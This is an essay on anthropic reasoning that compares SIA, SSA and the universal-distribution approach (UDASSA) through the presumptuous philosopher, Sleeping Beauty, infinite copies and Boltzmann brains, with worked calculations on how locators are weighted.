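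Carlsmith agrees that the philosopher's confidence is a very bad result, but he argues that we should consider accepting it. One reason is that SSA can lead to similar confidence. Suppose both theories put the Earth at the centre of a sphere of space, with a larger sphere under T2, and every other observer can tell that he is not at the centre. Only people on Earth have our evidence, so under SIA the odds stay even and the philosopher waits for the experiment. Under SSA, if the reference class includes everyone, T1 is far more likely because we are a larger fraction of its observers.

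His more important argument is that the philosopher reasons just as thirders do in Sleeping Beauty. If two wakings under tails make tails twice as likely as heads, a trillion wakings should make it a trillion times as likely. To reject the philosopher's reasoning, we would have to give up the answer of one third or find some number of wakings at which the reasoning stops working.

Cian Dorr argues for that answer without relying on a theory of anthropic reasoning. Suppose the researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, but if it landed heads, they ring a bell an hour after she wakes on Tuesday. Before the hour is up, she should give each of the four possible wakings a credence of 1/4. If the hour passes without a bell, she can rule out the Tuesday waking after heads, which leaves three equally likely wakings and a credence of 1/3 in heads. SSA gives the same answer if all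 four wakings are in the reference class. But if the researchers instead let her sleep through Tuesday after heads, SSA gives heads a credence of 1/2. It is hard to see why her credence should depend on whether the waking she has ruled out would have included a bell or would never have happened.

The most serious reply is to accept one third for Beauty but deny that the argument extends to theories. Researchers could repeat her experiment and count the wakings, but there is no similar series of universes in which T1 is true in some and T2 in others. *What, Precisely, Is Carter's Doomsday Argument?* holds that we may favour outcomes with more observers when the outcomes are chance events within one theory, but not when they are rival theories, and it attributes the same practice to Carter. On this view, the occupant in the ten rooms case would give heads a probability of 1/11.

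This reply lets us keep both of the popular answers, but it treats similar cases differently. Suppose that instead of tossing a coin, the machine calculates a digit of π that nobody has calculated before, and creates one person if it is even and ten if it is odd. No chance is involved and the digit could not have been different, so the occupant should apparently give "one person" a credence of 1/2, rather than the 1/11 she gives it in the coin case. Yet she knows no more about the coin than about the digit, and Carlsmith says it isn't clear to him why such a difference between them should matter.

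We can also extend Dorr's argument to theories. Suppose T1 had as many observers as T2, but all except 10²⁴ of them heard a bell. If you heard no bell, you would be right to favour T2 by a trillion to one. Someone who stays at even odds in the original story must therefore think it matters a great deal that the people who would have heard the bell do not exist.

Perhaps it does. Jesse Clifton, commenting on Carlsmith's *SIA > SSA, part 4* (2021), compares finding himself alive to drawing one ball from an urn that holds either 10 or 100, which, as with Burock's wolf, does not favour the larger number. Clifton prefers SSA with the narrowest reference class and accepts its answer of 1/2 in the jacket case. His comparison works only if I was bound to exist in any world where someone has my evidence, so that my existence tells me nothing about how many such people there are. A defender of SIA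 thinks I might have failed to exist even though someone just like me did, and that more such people would have made my existence more likely. Carlsmith illustrates this with God pulling people out of a hat of possible people, and admits that the picture relies on suspicious metaphysical assumptions. Neither SSA nor SIA follows from Bayes' rule.

### Infinitely many copies

T1 and T2 are at least finite. SIA has more trouble with hypotheses that someone can invent on the spot, because it is easy to add copies of an observer faster than the hypothesis loses plausibility. If you give a prior of 10⁻²⁰ to the hypothesis that an advanced civilisation is running 10⁴⁰ simulations of exactly your present experience, SIA still makes it 10²⁰ times as likely as an ordinary world that contains you once. Carlsmith compares this to expected utility theory's trouble with tiny probabilities of enormous payoffs,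 and hopes that a solution to one may help with the other.

If the prior does not fall fast enough, SIA stops giving probabilities at all. Suppose that for every whole number k from 1 upwards there is a world with prior 1/2ᵏ that contains 2ᵏ observers with my evidence. These priors add up to 1 and every world is finite. But SIA gives each world a weight of

1/2ᵏ × 2ᵏ = 1,

and the total of the weights, which is also the expected number of observers with my evidence, is infinite. Dividing by it would give every world a probability of zero. SSA copes with this case if the reference class is finite in each world, since it uses only the fraction of the class that has my evidence.

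Both rules fail in a single world with infinitely many copies, even when we are certain which world is real. Credences over an infinite list of copies must add up to 1, but equal credences add up to infinity if each is positive, however small, and to zero if each is zero. There is therefore no uniform distribution over the list.

Infinite worlds are no easier to compare. Under SIA, any world with a positive prior and infinitely many copies of me has infinite weight, so I should be certain that I live in such a world. But if there are two such worlds, I can't say which is more likely, because the calculation divides infinity by infinity. Under SSA, the fraction n/r is also undefined if infinitely many members of an infinite reference class have my evidence. If only finitely many do, the fraction is zero, and I should be certain that the universe is not infinite.

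Cosmologists might try to rescue SSA by counting the observers inside a growing sphere. If the fraction who have my evidence approaches a limit, they can use that limit in place of n/r, but the limit depends on where the observers are. In an endless row of people wearing red and blue jackets, the fraction in red approaches 1/2 if the colours alternate. The same people could rearrange themselves so that two in blue follow each one in red, and the fraction would then approach 1/3. Nobody has to leave the row or change jackets, because there are infinitely many of each colour. In some arrangements the fraction has no limit.

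### Unequal shares

Dividing credence among infinitely many copies is a problem because the shares have to be equal. Frank Arntzenius and Cian Dorr propose that self-locating priors, the credences a person gives to different locations before considering her own evidence, need not be uniform. The people in an endless row could then get 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which add up to 1.

*Self-locating priors, primary intensions, and cosmological measures* discusses a finite example from the physicist Sean Carroll, where unequal shares could also help. Two theories differ only in whether ten trillion intelligent lizards live on a planet orbiting the star Tau Ceti. If we are typical observers, the lizard theory predicts that we are probably lizards. We are not, so it seems we can reject the theory without looking at Tau Ceti. The paper replies that the name "Tau Ceti" picks out a star by its relation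 to us, so the theory already says that the lizards live somewhere other than where we are. Given this, we should not expect to be lizards.

That is true, but it leaves open how plausible the theory was to start with. If we describe the lizard world without mentioning ourselves and give every observer in it an equal share, people on Earth get very little, and the penalty appears in the prior instead. If the humans and the lizards got half each, regardless of their numbers, the penalty would only be a factor of two. But without equal shares, we need another reason to choose one division over the rest. We could treat each species alike, but that would not help with an endless row of exact copies, where we would still have to decide which copy gets the 1/2.

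## The universal distribution as a prior over worlds and locations

Someone who gives unequal shares of credence to exact copies needs a rule for which copies get more, and the universal distribution provides one. Under this distribution, the copy in room 1 may get more credence than the copy in room 1,000,003 because a shorter program can find it. Ray Solomonoff developed the underlying theory in the 1960s to predict any sequence of data, and people began applying it to anthropic reasoning in the late 1990s.

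### Random programs

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, relate Solomonoff induction to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and William of Ockham advised discarding all but the simplest. Solomonoff induction keeps every theory that fits but gives simpler ones more weight. It treats each theory as a computer program and counts shorter programs as simpler.

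The definition uses a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program and never runs out of memory. Suppose we toss a fair coin for each bit of its input until it has read a whole program. No program is the beginning of a longer one, so it is always clear where a program ends. A particular program of L bits then comes up with probability 2^(−L). The universal distribution m gives a string of bits x the probability that the machine prints x and stops:

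m(x) = Σ 2^(−length of p), summed over all programs p that output x.

Some programs run forever, so these probabilities add up to less than 1. This doesn't affect what follows, because we only need their ratios.

The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x. Hal Finney's web page *Summary of UDASSA* gives the rough rule that m(x) is 2^(−K(x)). The shortest program contributes exactly this much to the sum, and Leonid Levin proved that the longer programs raise the total by at most a constant factor, the same for every string.

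A short loop can print a million zeros, so the complexity of that string may be only a few hundred bits. A record of a million coin tosses usually has no pattern, so its shortest program has to contain more or less the whole record. Most strings are like the coin record, because there are fewer than 2^(n−10) programs shorter than n − 10 bits. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits can therefore be produced by a program more than 10 bits shorter than the string.

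### The choice of machine

The distribution is "universal" because it does nearly as well as any rival that a computer could use. Let P be a computable probability distribution and let k be the length of a program that computes it. We can specify x by giving that program, followed by a code in which the strings that P makes likely are short. An efficient code needs about −log₂ P(x) bits for x, so the whole description takes about k − log₂ P(x) bits. Up to a constant factor, this means that

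m(x) ≥ 2^(−k) × P(x).

Mathematicians call this property dominance. In *UD + ASSA*, Finney (2005) gives it as his reason for thinking the universal distribution may be the only natural choice. Dominance limits how far m can fall below another distribution but not how far m can exceed it, so his description of m as within a constant factor of any other distribution is right in only one direction. For example, if P treats every bit as a coin toss, m gives a string of a million zeros vastly more probability than P does.

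Dominance is very useful for predicting a long sequence. Suppose the process behind the data takes 500 bits to describe. Someone using Solomonoff's method may predict worse at first than someone who knows the process, but the probability she gives the whole sequence is always at least about 2^(−500) times the probability he gives it. This bound holds however long the sequence is, so her average disadvantage per prediction shrinks towards zero as the sequence grows.

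The choice of machine has a similar effect. To run a program written for machine V on machine U, we put an interpreter in front of it. If the interpreter is c bits long, K(x) is at most c bits more on U than on V, and the probabilities fall by a factor of at most 2^c. For a hundred-bit interpreter, this limit is about 10³⁰. In a long sequence of predictions, the data eventually outweigh even a factor that large. But the occupants of the ten rooms all have the same data before they look at the door, so those data can't correct a bad choice of machine.

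A bad choice of universal machine could make an occupant almost certain that she is in room 7. We can build such a machine, V, from any universal machine U. If the first bit of V's input is 0, V simulates the tails world and prints the experience of the person in room 7. If the first bit is 1, V runs the rest of its input as U would. V is also universal, and every program for U needs just one more bit to run on V.

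Nobody would choose the machine V except to get this result, but it is hard to say what makes a machine a reasonable choice. In *Anthropics in a Tegmark Multiverse*, Christiano (2011) proposed using the universal distribution for anthropic reasoning. One reader objected that the constant is large enough to make the theory fit almost any laws of physics. Another asked which machine to use, and Christiano replied that he had no idea and did not see why there would be a good argument for one over the others.

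Another difficulty is that no program can compute K(x) for every x. If one could, we could use it to write a short program that searches for the first string with a complexity of more than a million bits and prints it. That program would be much shorter than a million bits, so the string's complexity would also be less than a million bits, which is a contradiction.

We can approximate m(x) from below by running all programs in parallel and adding 2^(−length) whenever one prints x and stops. Finney considers this good enough for his purposes. However, we never know how close the running total is to the true value, because a short program that is still running may later print x and stop.

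### Why observations come with locations

Suppose x records everything that one person has experienced up to now. A program that simulates her whole universe can output x only if it also has instructions for finding her in the simulation and printing her experience. These instructions are the locator. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* similarly argues that an agent that tests its models by predicting its own sense data needs "bridge hypotheses", which connect the things in its model with what it senses.

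The definition of m requires a program to output x and nothing else. Suppose we instead left out the locator and counted every program that produces her experience at some point while it runs. A very short program can count through all strings of bits in order, and it will eventually produce every possible experience. If we counted this program in full, it would give every experience a large weight, and we could hardly call any experience more likely than another.

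Suppose an occupant of one of the ten rooms knows that the coin landed tails and is about to look at her door. Simulating the tails world won't give her a probability of seeing a 7, because all ten numbers appear in it. To get one, she needs a prior that divides its weight among the ten rooms. So anyone with a complete prior over their own future observations has also set q₁ through q₁₀, the credences about rooms that the weak anthropic principle leaves open.

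To use m this way, we also have to write an experience as a string. Issa Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* suggests taking a snapshot of the brain and encoding it in some standard format. A reader of Christiano's post doubted that an experience has definite boundaries, because if an old memory that takes a long time to recall is part of my present experience, it isn't clear why the notebook in front of me isn't. We can leave this open in the ten-room case, because the string is the same for every possible occupant, however we encode it.

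### UDASSA

Dai (1998), in *ANNOUNCE*, invited people to join a new mailing list about the idea that all possible universes exist. The topics he suggested included what prior we should have about which universe we are in, and whether we should expect that universe to contain many observers, perhaps infinitely many. The same day, in *Re: algorithmic complexity of God* (1998), he compared a paper about computing every universe with a theory by the physicist Max Tegmark and found their ideas similar and complementary.

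According to Rice's page, Dai first proposed UDASSA on that list. UDASSA stands for the universal distribution plus the absolute self-selection assumption. Under the universal distribution, an observer-moment's measure is the probability that the machine outputs it. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you should expect to be a given observer-moment with probability proportional to its measure.

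Finney set out the theory in a July 2005 message, *Summary of UDASSA*. He describes the absolute self-selection assumption as a variant of Bostrom's self-sampling assumption that applies to observer-moments. Moments with more measure are more likely to be drawn, whereas Bostrom's version gives each candidate an equal chance. Finney admits that this part of the theory is vague, especially about the passage of time, since it is unclear whether a person is one observer-moment now and another later. He considers the universal distribution much more important than this assumption.

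Christiano reached the same idea in April 2011. He wrote that people typically use a complexity prior to choose a universe and some other principle to choose an observer in it, and he suggested applying the complexity prior directly to experiences. According to Rice, Dai commented that this had been his main approach until he gave it up for updateless decision theory. Christiano then credited Dai in his post, and published a second post about UDASSA nine days after the first.

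### The prior and the metaphysics

Finney and Christiano both combine the prior with a claim about what exists. Finney assumes that only information objects exist, and he counts integers, programs, universes and observers among them. Christiano suspects that he would be conscious as long as his thoughts were mathematically possible, even if no physical world produced them. Both made these remarks in discussions where participants commonly assumed that every possible universe exists.

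We don't need these claims to use the universal distribution. Someone who believes in a single physical universe can still use m as a prior over which universe it is and where she is in it. She must assume that a computer could generate her observations, at least with the help of random bits. A reader of Christiano's post pointed out that the theory therefore seems to leave out any copies of us in worlds that no computer can simulate. The assumption may be wrong, but it is much weaker than the claim that only information exists.

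Separating the prior from the metaphysics also removes a problem Finney raises against his own view. A very short program outputs the number 3, so this number has far more measure than any person. If we are information objects and are more likely to be ones with high measure, why are we not the number 3? Finney replies that we should consider only objects similar to us in nature and complexity, which brings back something like a reference class. Someone who uses m only as a prior doesn't face this question, because her evidence is her experience and she discards every program that does not output it, including the program for the number 3. The weight of that program has no effect on the ratios between the programs that remain.

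### Adding up the locators

Finney strongly suspects that most of our measure comes from programs with two parts, one that creates a universe and one that selects an observer from it. The alternative he has in mind is a program that stores the whole experience directly. At one bit per neuron, the figure Neal used for memories, that would take about 10¹¹ bits. Only about 820 bits are needed to pick out any cell of space and time in the visible universe, even if each cell is as small as the Planck scale, where present physics stops working. The comparison is rough, because a two-part program also needs the laws of physics, instructions for reading an experience from a brain, and perhaps a long record of how chance events turned out. Not everyone accepts that the shortest programs divide neatly into two parts.

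A reader objected to Christiano that a world and a pointer to an observer together determine the observer's experience, so they must contain at least as much information as the experience alone, and the theory should therefore favour a mind with no world around it. Christiano answered that Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces the experience, and that a program which generates a world and then locates the observer is shorter than one which describes the experience directly. Similarly, writing out a thousand digits of π takes about 3,300 bits, but a short program can calculate π and print a thousand digits starting from the millionth, even though it must also compute all the earlier digits, which it never prints.

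Suppose, then, that a program consists of a description of a world w, which takes b(w) bits, followed by a locator i, which takes b(i) bits. The probability of getting both parts by tossing coins is 2^(−b(w)) × 2^(−b(i)). Many locators may lead to someone with my evidence, and each makes a separate program. Adding up these programs gives the total weight of the world:

weight of w = 2^(−b(w)) × Σ 2^(−b(i)), summed over the locators in w that lead to my evidence.

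My credence in a world w is w's weight divided by the total weight of all worlds. Given w, my credence in a location is that location's share of the total weight of the locations in w.

Rice questions this step. All the occupants of the ten rooms have the same experience, so they correspond to one string, and the universal distribution gives that string a single measure. From this measure an occupant can tell how likely her experience is, but apparently not how likely heads is. We can answer by keeping track of which world each program simulates, as the formula does. Programs that simulate the heads world also have different outputs from those that simulate the tails world once somebody tells her how the coin landed.

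SIA and SSA are both special cases of the formula if we read 2^(−b(w)) as the prior of a world. Let n(w) again be the number of observers in w with my evidence. If every locator takes L bits in every world, the sum is n(w) × 2^(−L), and the constant factor 2^(−L) cancels, which leaves SIA. If a locator instead takes log₂ r(w) bits, where r(w) is the size of the reference class in w, each locator contributes 1/r(w) and the sum is n(w)/r(w), as in SSA. In these terms, the two rules differ in whether finding a person takes more bits in a world with more people.

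### Three locators for the ten rooms

To apply the formula to the ten rooms, we need the number of bits that describe each world. The same rules of physics and the same machine operate under heads and tails, so it seems reasonable to use one bit for the result of the toss in either case. The extra people under tails require no more bits, because they follow from the result.

A reader of Christiano's post worried that the theory might give ten heads in a row from a fair coin a probability higher than 1 in 1,024, because ten heads is a simpler pattern than a jumble of heads and tails. Christiano conceded that the probability may be slightly higher but said that the same is true of Solomonoff's method in general. The effect is probably tiny. A program that reads the results directly from its input needs ten bits for any sequence. An instruction that made ten particular coins land heads would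 help only if it took about ten bits or fewer, and just specifying which ten coins would probably take more.

If the two worlds have equally long descriptions, their weights depend only on the locators. Suppose the locator is a room number with a fixed length of four bits, which gives 16 addresses, enough for ten rooms. Each address has a weight of 1/16. Under heads, only one address leads to an occupant, so the weights of the occupied addresses sum to 1/16. Under tails, ten do, so the sum is 10/16. The credence in heads is therefore 1/11, and the credence in each room given tails is 1/10, the same as under SIA.

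Suppose instead that the program finds all the people in the world and draws one of them at random. Under heads there is only one person to draw. Under tails, the program can read four random bits, which make a number from 0 to 15, and read four more whenever the number does not match one of the ten people. The probability of drawing a particular person is

1/16 × (1 + 6/16 + (6/16)² + …) = 1/10.

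The ten people's shares add up to 1, the same total as under heads, so the credence in heads is 1/2, as in SSA with everyone in the reference class. The universal distribution includes programs like this one. A character in Arbital's *Solomonoff induction* describes Solomonoff's prior as a mixture of all computable probability distributions, and a random draw from a list of people is one such distribution.

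A locator could also use shorter codes for smaller numbers. One common scheme, the Elias gamma code, writes a number in binary and puts one zero in front of it for every digit after the first. Room 1 is then 1, room 2 is 010, and room 10 is 0001010. The zeros show how long the number is, so the code needs no end marker.

| Rooms | Bits for each | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1/2 | 64/128 |
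| 2–3 | 3 | 1/8 | 32/128 |
| 4–7 | 5 | 1/32 | 16/128 |
| 8–10 | 7 | 1/128 | 3/128 |

Under heads, only room 1 counts, and the sum is 64/128. Under tails, the sum is 115/128. The credence in heads is therefore

64 / (64 + 115) = 64/179 ≈ 0.36.

Given tails, the occupant should assign a probability of 64/115, or about 56%, to being in room 1 and less than 1% to being in room 10.

| Locator | Heads, on waking | Room 1, given tails | Heads, after seeing a 1 |
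|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-length room number | 1/11 | 1/10 | 1/2 |
| Random draw from the people | 1/2 | 1/10 | 10/11 |
| Elias gamma code | 64/179 | 64/115 | 1/2 |

The two locators that use room numbers give the same result after she sees a 1, because room 1 has the same address whichever way the coin landed. The random draw is less likely to pick the person in room 1 under tails than under heads, so seeing a 1 makes heads much more likely.

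Rice finds the same ambiguity in Sleeping Beauty. If each of the three possible wakings takes the same number of bits to locate, Beauty's credence in heads is 1/3. If instead one bit gives the result of the toss and, after tails, a second bit gives the day, the heads waking has weight 1/2 and each tails waking has weight 1/4, so her credence in heads is 1/2. Rice says it isn't clear which description is right.

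We don't have to pick one locator, because m includes all of them. Each locator contributes its sums multiplied by 2^(−length of the instructions for using it). Alignment Forum's *UDASSA* explains that "universal" means the likelihood ratio between UDASSA and another sampling assumption has a bound that depends only on how complicated the other assumption is.

If the three schemes above were the only ones and their instructions were equally long, the contributions would be 8/128, 128/128 and 64/128 under heads, and 80/128, 128/128 and 115/128 under tails. The credence in heads would then be 200/523, or about 0.38. If the instructions for the random draw were ten bits longer than the others, the credence would fall to about 0.27, and if they were ten bits shorter, it would be almost exactly 1/2. An interpreter for another machine could easily be longer than ten bits, so the occupant's answer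 may depend on which machine she chose.

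## Copies, infinite worlds and how much the universal distribution tells us

The choice of machine can change the occupant's credences a great deal, but every machine limits how far extra copies can raise a world's probability. SIA has no such limit. The limit allows the universal distribution to give definite answers even in infinite worlds, but it also means that people whose experiences are exactly alike get unequal probabilities.

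### A ceiling on copies

As with programs, no locator can be the beginning of another. If we toss a coin for each bit and stop at the first complete locator, the tosses can't produce two different locators, so the probabilities of all the locators add up to at most 1. This is called Kraft's inequality.

The weight of a world is 2^(−b(w)) times the total weight of the locators that lead to someone with my evidence. That total is at most 1, so the world's weight is at most 2^(−b(w)), however many copies of me it contains. SIA replaces the total with n(w), the number of copies, which has no upper limit.

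We can see the effect in the ten-room case if the locators use the Elias gamma code. A room number with d binary digits takes 2d − 1 bits, and there are 2^(d−1) such numbers, so together they have a weight of

2^(d−1) × 2^(−(2d−1)) = 2^(−d).

Now suppose that tails creates a person in every room of an endless row. The total weight under tails is 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 1. Heads still creates one person in room 1, with a weight of 1/2, so the credence in heads is

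(1/2) / (1/2 + 1) = 1/3.

| People under tails | Heads, Elias gamma code | Heads, SIA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 0.358 | 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.336 | 0.010 |
| 1,000 | 0.334 | 0.001 |
| Infinitely many | 1/3 | not well defined |

SIA fails in the last row because equal shares for infinitely many rooms can't add up to 1. The Elias gamma code works because it gives the rooms unequal shares that do add up to 1. Given tails, the occupant has probability 1/2 of being in room 1 and 1/8 each for rooms 2 and 3.

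The ceiling also helps when every world is finite but the expected number of observers is infinite. *Anthropics in infinite universes* points out that SIA already breaks down in this case. In the earlier example, world k had a prior of 1/2ᵏ and contained 2ᵏ observers. If we locate the observers with the Elias gamma code, no world's weight can exceed its prior, and the weights sum to 31/42. The world with two observers then has a probability of about 42%.

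### Where the extra people are

The ceiling restrains the presumptuous philosopher less than the table suggests. The credence in heads stays above 1/3 only because room 1 has a short address. If heads put its one person in room 1,000, her address would take 19 bits, and the credence in heads would be about 1 in 524,000 against an endless row under tails. In general, if the locators that lead to me in one world have total weight s, extra copies in another world can multiply that world's odds by at most 1/s. This ceiling is very high when I am hard to find, because s is then tiny.

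The philosopher compared T1, with 10²⁴ observers, and T2, with 10³⁶. For simplicity, suppose all of them have our evidence. If the locators number the observers with the Elias gamma code, the observers in T1 get almost all the available weight. The extra observers in T2 add only about one part in 10²⁴, so the odds stay even and the philosopher has no reason to call off the experiment.

This also breaks a symmetry in SIA, under which having ten times as many copies always makes a world ten times as likely. Under the Elias gamma code, going from 1 copy to 10 multiplies a world's weight by 1.8, and going from 10 to 100 multiplies it by only 1.1.

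Finding person number n takes log₂ n bits for the number itself, plus additional bits to show where the number ends. Without the additional bits, her weight would be 1/n, and the total weight would grow without limit as the number of people increased, although it would be only about 28 for a trillion people. The additional bits keep the total below 1.

The result is different if the locators give positions in space and time. About 820 bits are enough to pick out any cell in the visible universe, so n copies of me in that region have a total weight of n × 2^(−820). Doubling n doubles the weight, and the ceiling would matter only if copies filled most of the cells. Within a fixed volume, the universal distribution can therefore behave much like SIA. If T2 implies a trillion times as many people with our evidence as T1 does in the same volume, T2 gets the full trillion-to-one advantage.

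But T2 may spread its people at the same density through a universe a trillion times as large. Specifying a person's position with a fixed-length code then takes about 40 more bits, which makes each person's weight a trillion times smaller and cancels the effect of the extra people. So the philosopher's confidence depends on whether T2 has a denser population or just more space. The denser version is easier to check, because we would expect to have noticed some of the extra people nearby.

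### Boltzmann brains

Boltzmann brains are observers that arise from random fluctuations. If a theory is true and predicts far more Boltzmann brains than ordinary people with my evidence, both SSA and SIA imply that I am almost certainly a Boltzmann brain. Most Boltzmann brains fall apart at once, but remembering years of life doesn't rule out that I am one, because a Boltzmann brain could have false memories of those years.

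Some supporters of the universal distribution hope to avoid this conclusion because it takes so many bits to locate a Boltzmann brain. Carlsmith compares the idea to a world that contains a copy of *Hamlet* on a pedestal and a library of every possible book of a certain greater length. The library also contains the play, but "the book on the pedestal" is a much shorter description than any directions to the right shelf.

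As a rough estimate, suppose my memories take 10¹¹ bits to store and a fluctuation gets each bit right only by luck. About one random brain in 2^(10¹¹) matches mine. If the matching brains are scattered at random among the possible addresses, we should expect them to have about the same fraction of the total weight. That total is at most 1, so all the Boltzmann brains with my memories together have a weight of about 2^(−10¹¹) at most, even if there are infinitely many of them. A position for the ordinary me in the visible universe has a much larger weight, 2^(−820).

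The comparison is less decisive than it looks because it leaves out some of the bits needed to find the ordinary me. My memories depend on many chance events, and a program that finds me has to contain the results of enough of them to pick me out. If that record were nearly 10¹¹ bits long, the ordinary me's advantage would disappear. The record is probably much shorter, since one chance event long ago can affect many of my memories, but nobody knows its length.

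The estimate also assumes that the string to be explained contains all my memories, but a single moment of experience may include only a small part of what I could remember. If 10,000 bits were enough to describe that moment, Boltzmann brains having the same experience could have a weight as high as 2^(−10,000). The program for the ordinary me must include physics, a position, the chance events and a way to read an experience from a brain, and it might well be longer than 10,000 bits, so the argument is promising but unfinished.

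If the universal distribution works, it explains why we can still learn from observation in an infinite universe, where every possible observation occurs somewhere. *Anthropics in infinite universes* uses gravity as an example. Even if gravity didn't exist, there would be places where things happened to fall as if it did. Under the universal distribution, we can ignore those places because it takes so many bits to specify the people who live in them.

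### Unequal copies

Carlsmith objects to the unequal probabilities that make all this possible. He imagines a million people with identical experiences in rooms labelled 1 to 1,000,000. On his example machine, I am 27 times as likely to be in room 1 as in room 10, because "10" takes three more symbols in binary than "1" and each symbol divides the probability by three. He calls this "soul magnetism", as if people with short room numbers attracted more than their share of souls. All of these people are equally real, and it's hard to see why the length of a room number should affect which of them I am likely to be.

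The ratio also depends on the machine. It is 27 on Carlsmith's machine, 64 under the Elias gamma code and 1 if every room number has the same length. Dai (2007) takes this dependence as a reason not to treat any one universal distribution as objectively correct (*against UD+ASSA, part 2*).

The shortest real locator probably doesn't use room numbers. People who discuss the theory have suggested, sometimes as a joke, that I am more likely to be unusually tall or standing next to a large sign. A defender might answer that a program also needs bits to define a sign, so landmarks may not help much. Carlsmith accepts that room numbers are a caricature but thinks some other property would have the same effect. Whatever the property is, each extra bit needed to locate a person halves the probability of being that person on an ordinary binary machine.

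Some supporters interpret the weights as how much they care about each person, rather than their probability of being that person. They then don't have to explain how a room number could affect who someone is. But Carlsmith thinks caring 27 times as much about the person in room 1 as about the person in room 10 is a strange kind of prejudice, like giving more weight to the interests of people with blond hair.

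The best reply is that some inequality is unavoidable in an infinite world. At most a thousand people can have a probability of 1 in 1,000 or more, so everyone else in an endless row must have less. Under a rule that required equal shares only in finite worlds, we would have to know whether the row ever ends before we could compare rooms 1 and 2. Carlsmith grants this and thinks such a rule would be objectionably ad hoc.

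The reply shows that shares can't always be equal, but it doesn't settle which rooms should get the larger ones. The shares would still add up to 1 however we shuffled them among the rooms. Someone could therefore accept unequal shares, as Arntzenius and Dorr do, without choosing them by program length. Adlam denies that rationality requires equal shares even in finite cases, which would make the universal distribution's unequal shares permissible. But if no way of dividing credence among copies is rationally compelling, the universal distribution isn't compelling either.

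### Worlds and locators

The calculations so far add up programs that consist of a world followed by a locator. Carlsmith notes that this makes two assumptions. The first is that the shortest programs for my experience simulate a world and then read my experience from it. The second is that the world and the locator take up separate parts of the program, so we can compare locators while keeping the world fixed.

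Carlsmith considers the first assumption more plausible than the second. One argument for it is that we are observers in an external world and Solomonoff induction converges on the truth, so its best programs must describe us that way. Carlsmith worries that this begs the question, because it assumes that the external world exists and that the method finds the truth, when we wanted to know whether the method would lead us to an external world at all. Christiano, whose posts did much to spread the idea, told Carlsmith that he does not straightforwardly endorse the split.

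Even if the first assumption is right, a program might save bits by using the same information twice. Suppose the laws of physics take 1,000 bits and a position takes 820. An instruction to use the first 820 bits of the physics as a position might take only 30 bits. That position would have 2^790 times the weight of an ordinary one, and writing the same physics in a different notation could change which position gets the extra weight. Without the split, the total weight of all programs is still at most 1, but the length of a world's description no longer gives a separate ceiling on that world's weight.

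Carlsmith also wonders why a short locator would find a person. The program already contains the laws of physics, so a short locator would more naturally pick out something those laws describe, such as a quark. To find a person's observations, the program must in effect define "observation", which may take many bits. He isn't sure whether this is a further objection, since SSA and SIA don't explain why we are observers either. If we use the universal distribution only as a prior, we can discard the programs that output the history of a quark, as we did with the program for the number 3.

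### Guessing at the shortest locator

Carlsmith's most practical objection is that nobody knows which locator is shortest. In one of his examples, God tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, creates ten identical people in a row of rooms. The room numbers are the first ten primes, the people's hats get larger from right to left, and pigeons singing Britney Spears songs sit on every second hat. If the coin lands tails, there are 90 rooms arranged in much the same way. SIA gives heads a probability of 1/10, and SSA gives it 1/2 if the reference class contains only these people. To calculate the probability of heads under the universal distribution, we would have to know whether the shortest locator uses primes, hats, pigeons or something nobody has thought of.

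People who try to work out the answer in simpler cases reach opposite conclusions. A comment on *“UDT2” and “against UD+ASSA”* discusses an example in which the roll of a die affects how many clones of you exist. The commenter treats copies as SSA does, and thinks the probability of the result that creates more clones should stay at 0.1 rather than rise to 0.91, because the extra bits needed to specify which clone you are cancel the effect of the cloning.

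*Solomonoff Induction and Sleeping Beauty* argues for SIA's answer on the grounds that a waking can have more than one description. One bit, "heads", is enough to describe the waking after heads, and one bit, "Tuesday", is enough for the Tuesday waking, since Beauty wakes on Tuesday only after tails. The Monday waking after tails needs two bits, but we can write them in either order, as "tails, Monday" or "Monday, tails". Two programs of two bits together weigh as much as one program of one bit, so all three wakings have equal weight and the credence in heads is 1/3.

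But this leaves out the longer descriptions of the other two wakings. We can also describe the waking after heads as "Monday, heads" and the Tuesday waking as "tails, Tuesday". If we count every description, the weights are:

- heads: 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4
- tails and Monday: 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2
- tails and Tuesday: 1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4

These weights add up to 2, so each program also needs a first bit to specify whether the coin or the day comes next. The extra bit halves all the weights without changing their ratios. The credence in heads is then 3/8, between the answers of SIA and SSA.

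The post conjectures, without proof, that adding up all the descriptions also restores full SIA for the presumptuous philosopher. This can't hold in general, because Kraft's inequality limits the total weight of all the locators in a world, including several that lead to the same person. A world with enough copies must therefore get less weight than SIA would give it. The claim could still be roughly true where every locator is long, as with positions in a fixed volume.

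### Averaging over locators

If we don't know which locator is shortest, we might average over the possibilities. Suppose an occupant of the ten rooms accepts that some rooms are easier to find than others but has no idea which. She thinks the program numbers the rooms with the Elias gamma code, and she considers every order equally likely. Given tails, her credence in each room is then 1/10, which removes the inequality that Carlsmith objects to.

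It also brings back SIA's answer about the coin. Under tails, people occupy all ten rooms, so the total weight is 115/128 whatever the order. Under heads, there is one person, whose average weight is a tenth of this, so the credence in heads is 1/11. She could instead work out her credence in heads for each order and average the results, which seems better if one order is right and she doesn't know which. This gives about 0.08, so she is slightly more confident of tails than under SIA.

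The same thing happens whenever we make the weights more equal without letting them depend on how many people exist. If we treat a trillion people equally, we must accept odds of a trillion to one, and the philosopher can again tell the physicists that their experiment is unnecessary. Carlsmith makes this point against defenders who hope the real inequality is mild.

A locator that draws people at random avoids both problems in finite worlds, but it has SSA's problems instead, including the Doomsday argument. It doesn't work in infinite worlds, because there is no way to give everyone in an endless row an equal chance of being drawn. Averaging over every order of the row fails for the same reason.

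Defenders can say that an ideal method is useful even when we can only approximate it, and that nobody does a complete Bayesian calculation either. Carlsmith replies that a quick estimate of how much to trust a negative Covid test is a small version of the full calculation, with the same structure. When he guesses at the shortest locator, he is guessing what Solomonoff induction would answer, not doing a small version of it. This seems right to me for most anthropic questions. The ceiling is an exception, because we can prove that it exists without knowing the shortest locator.

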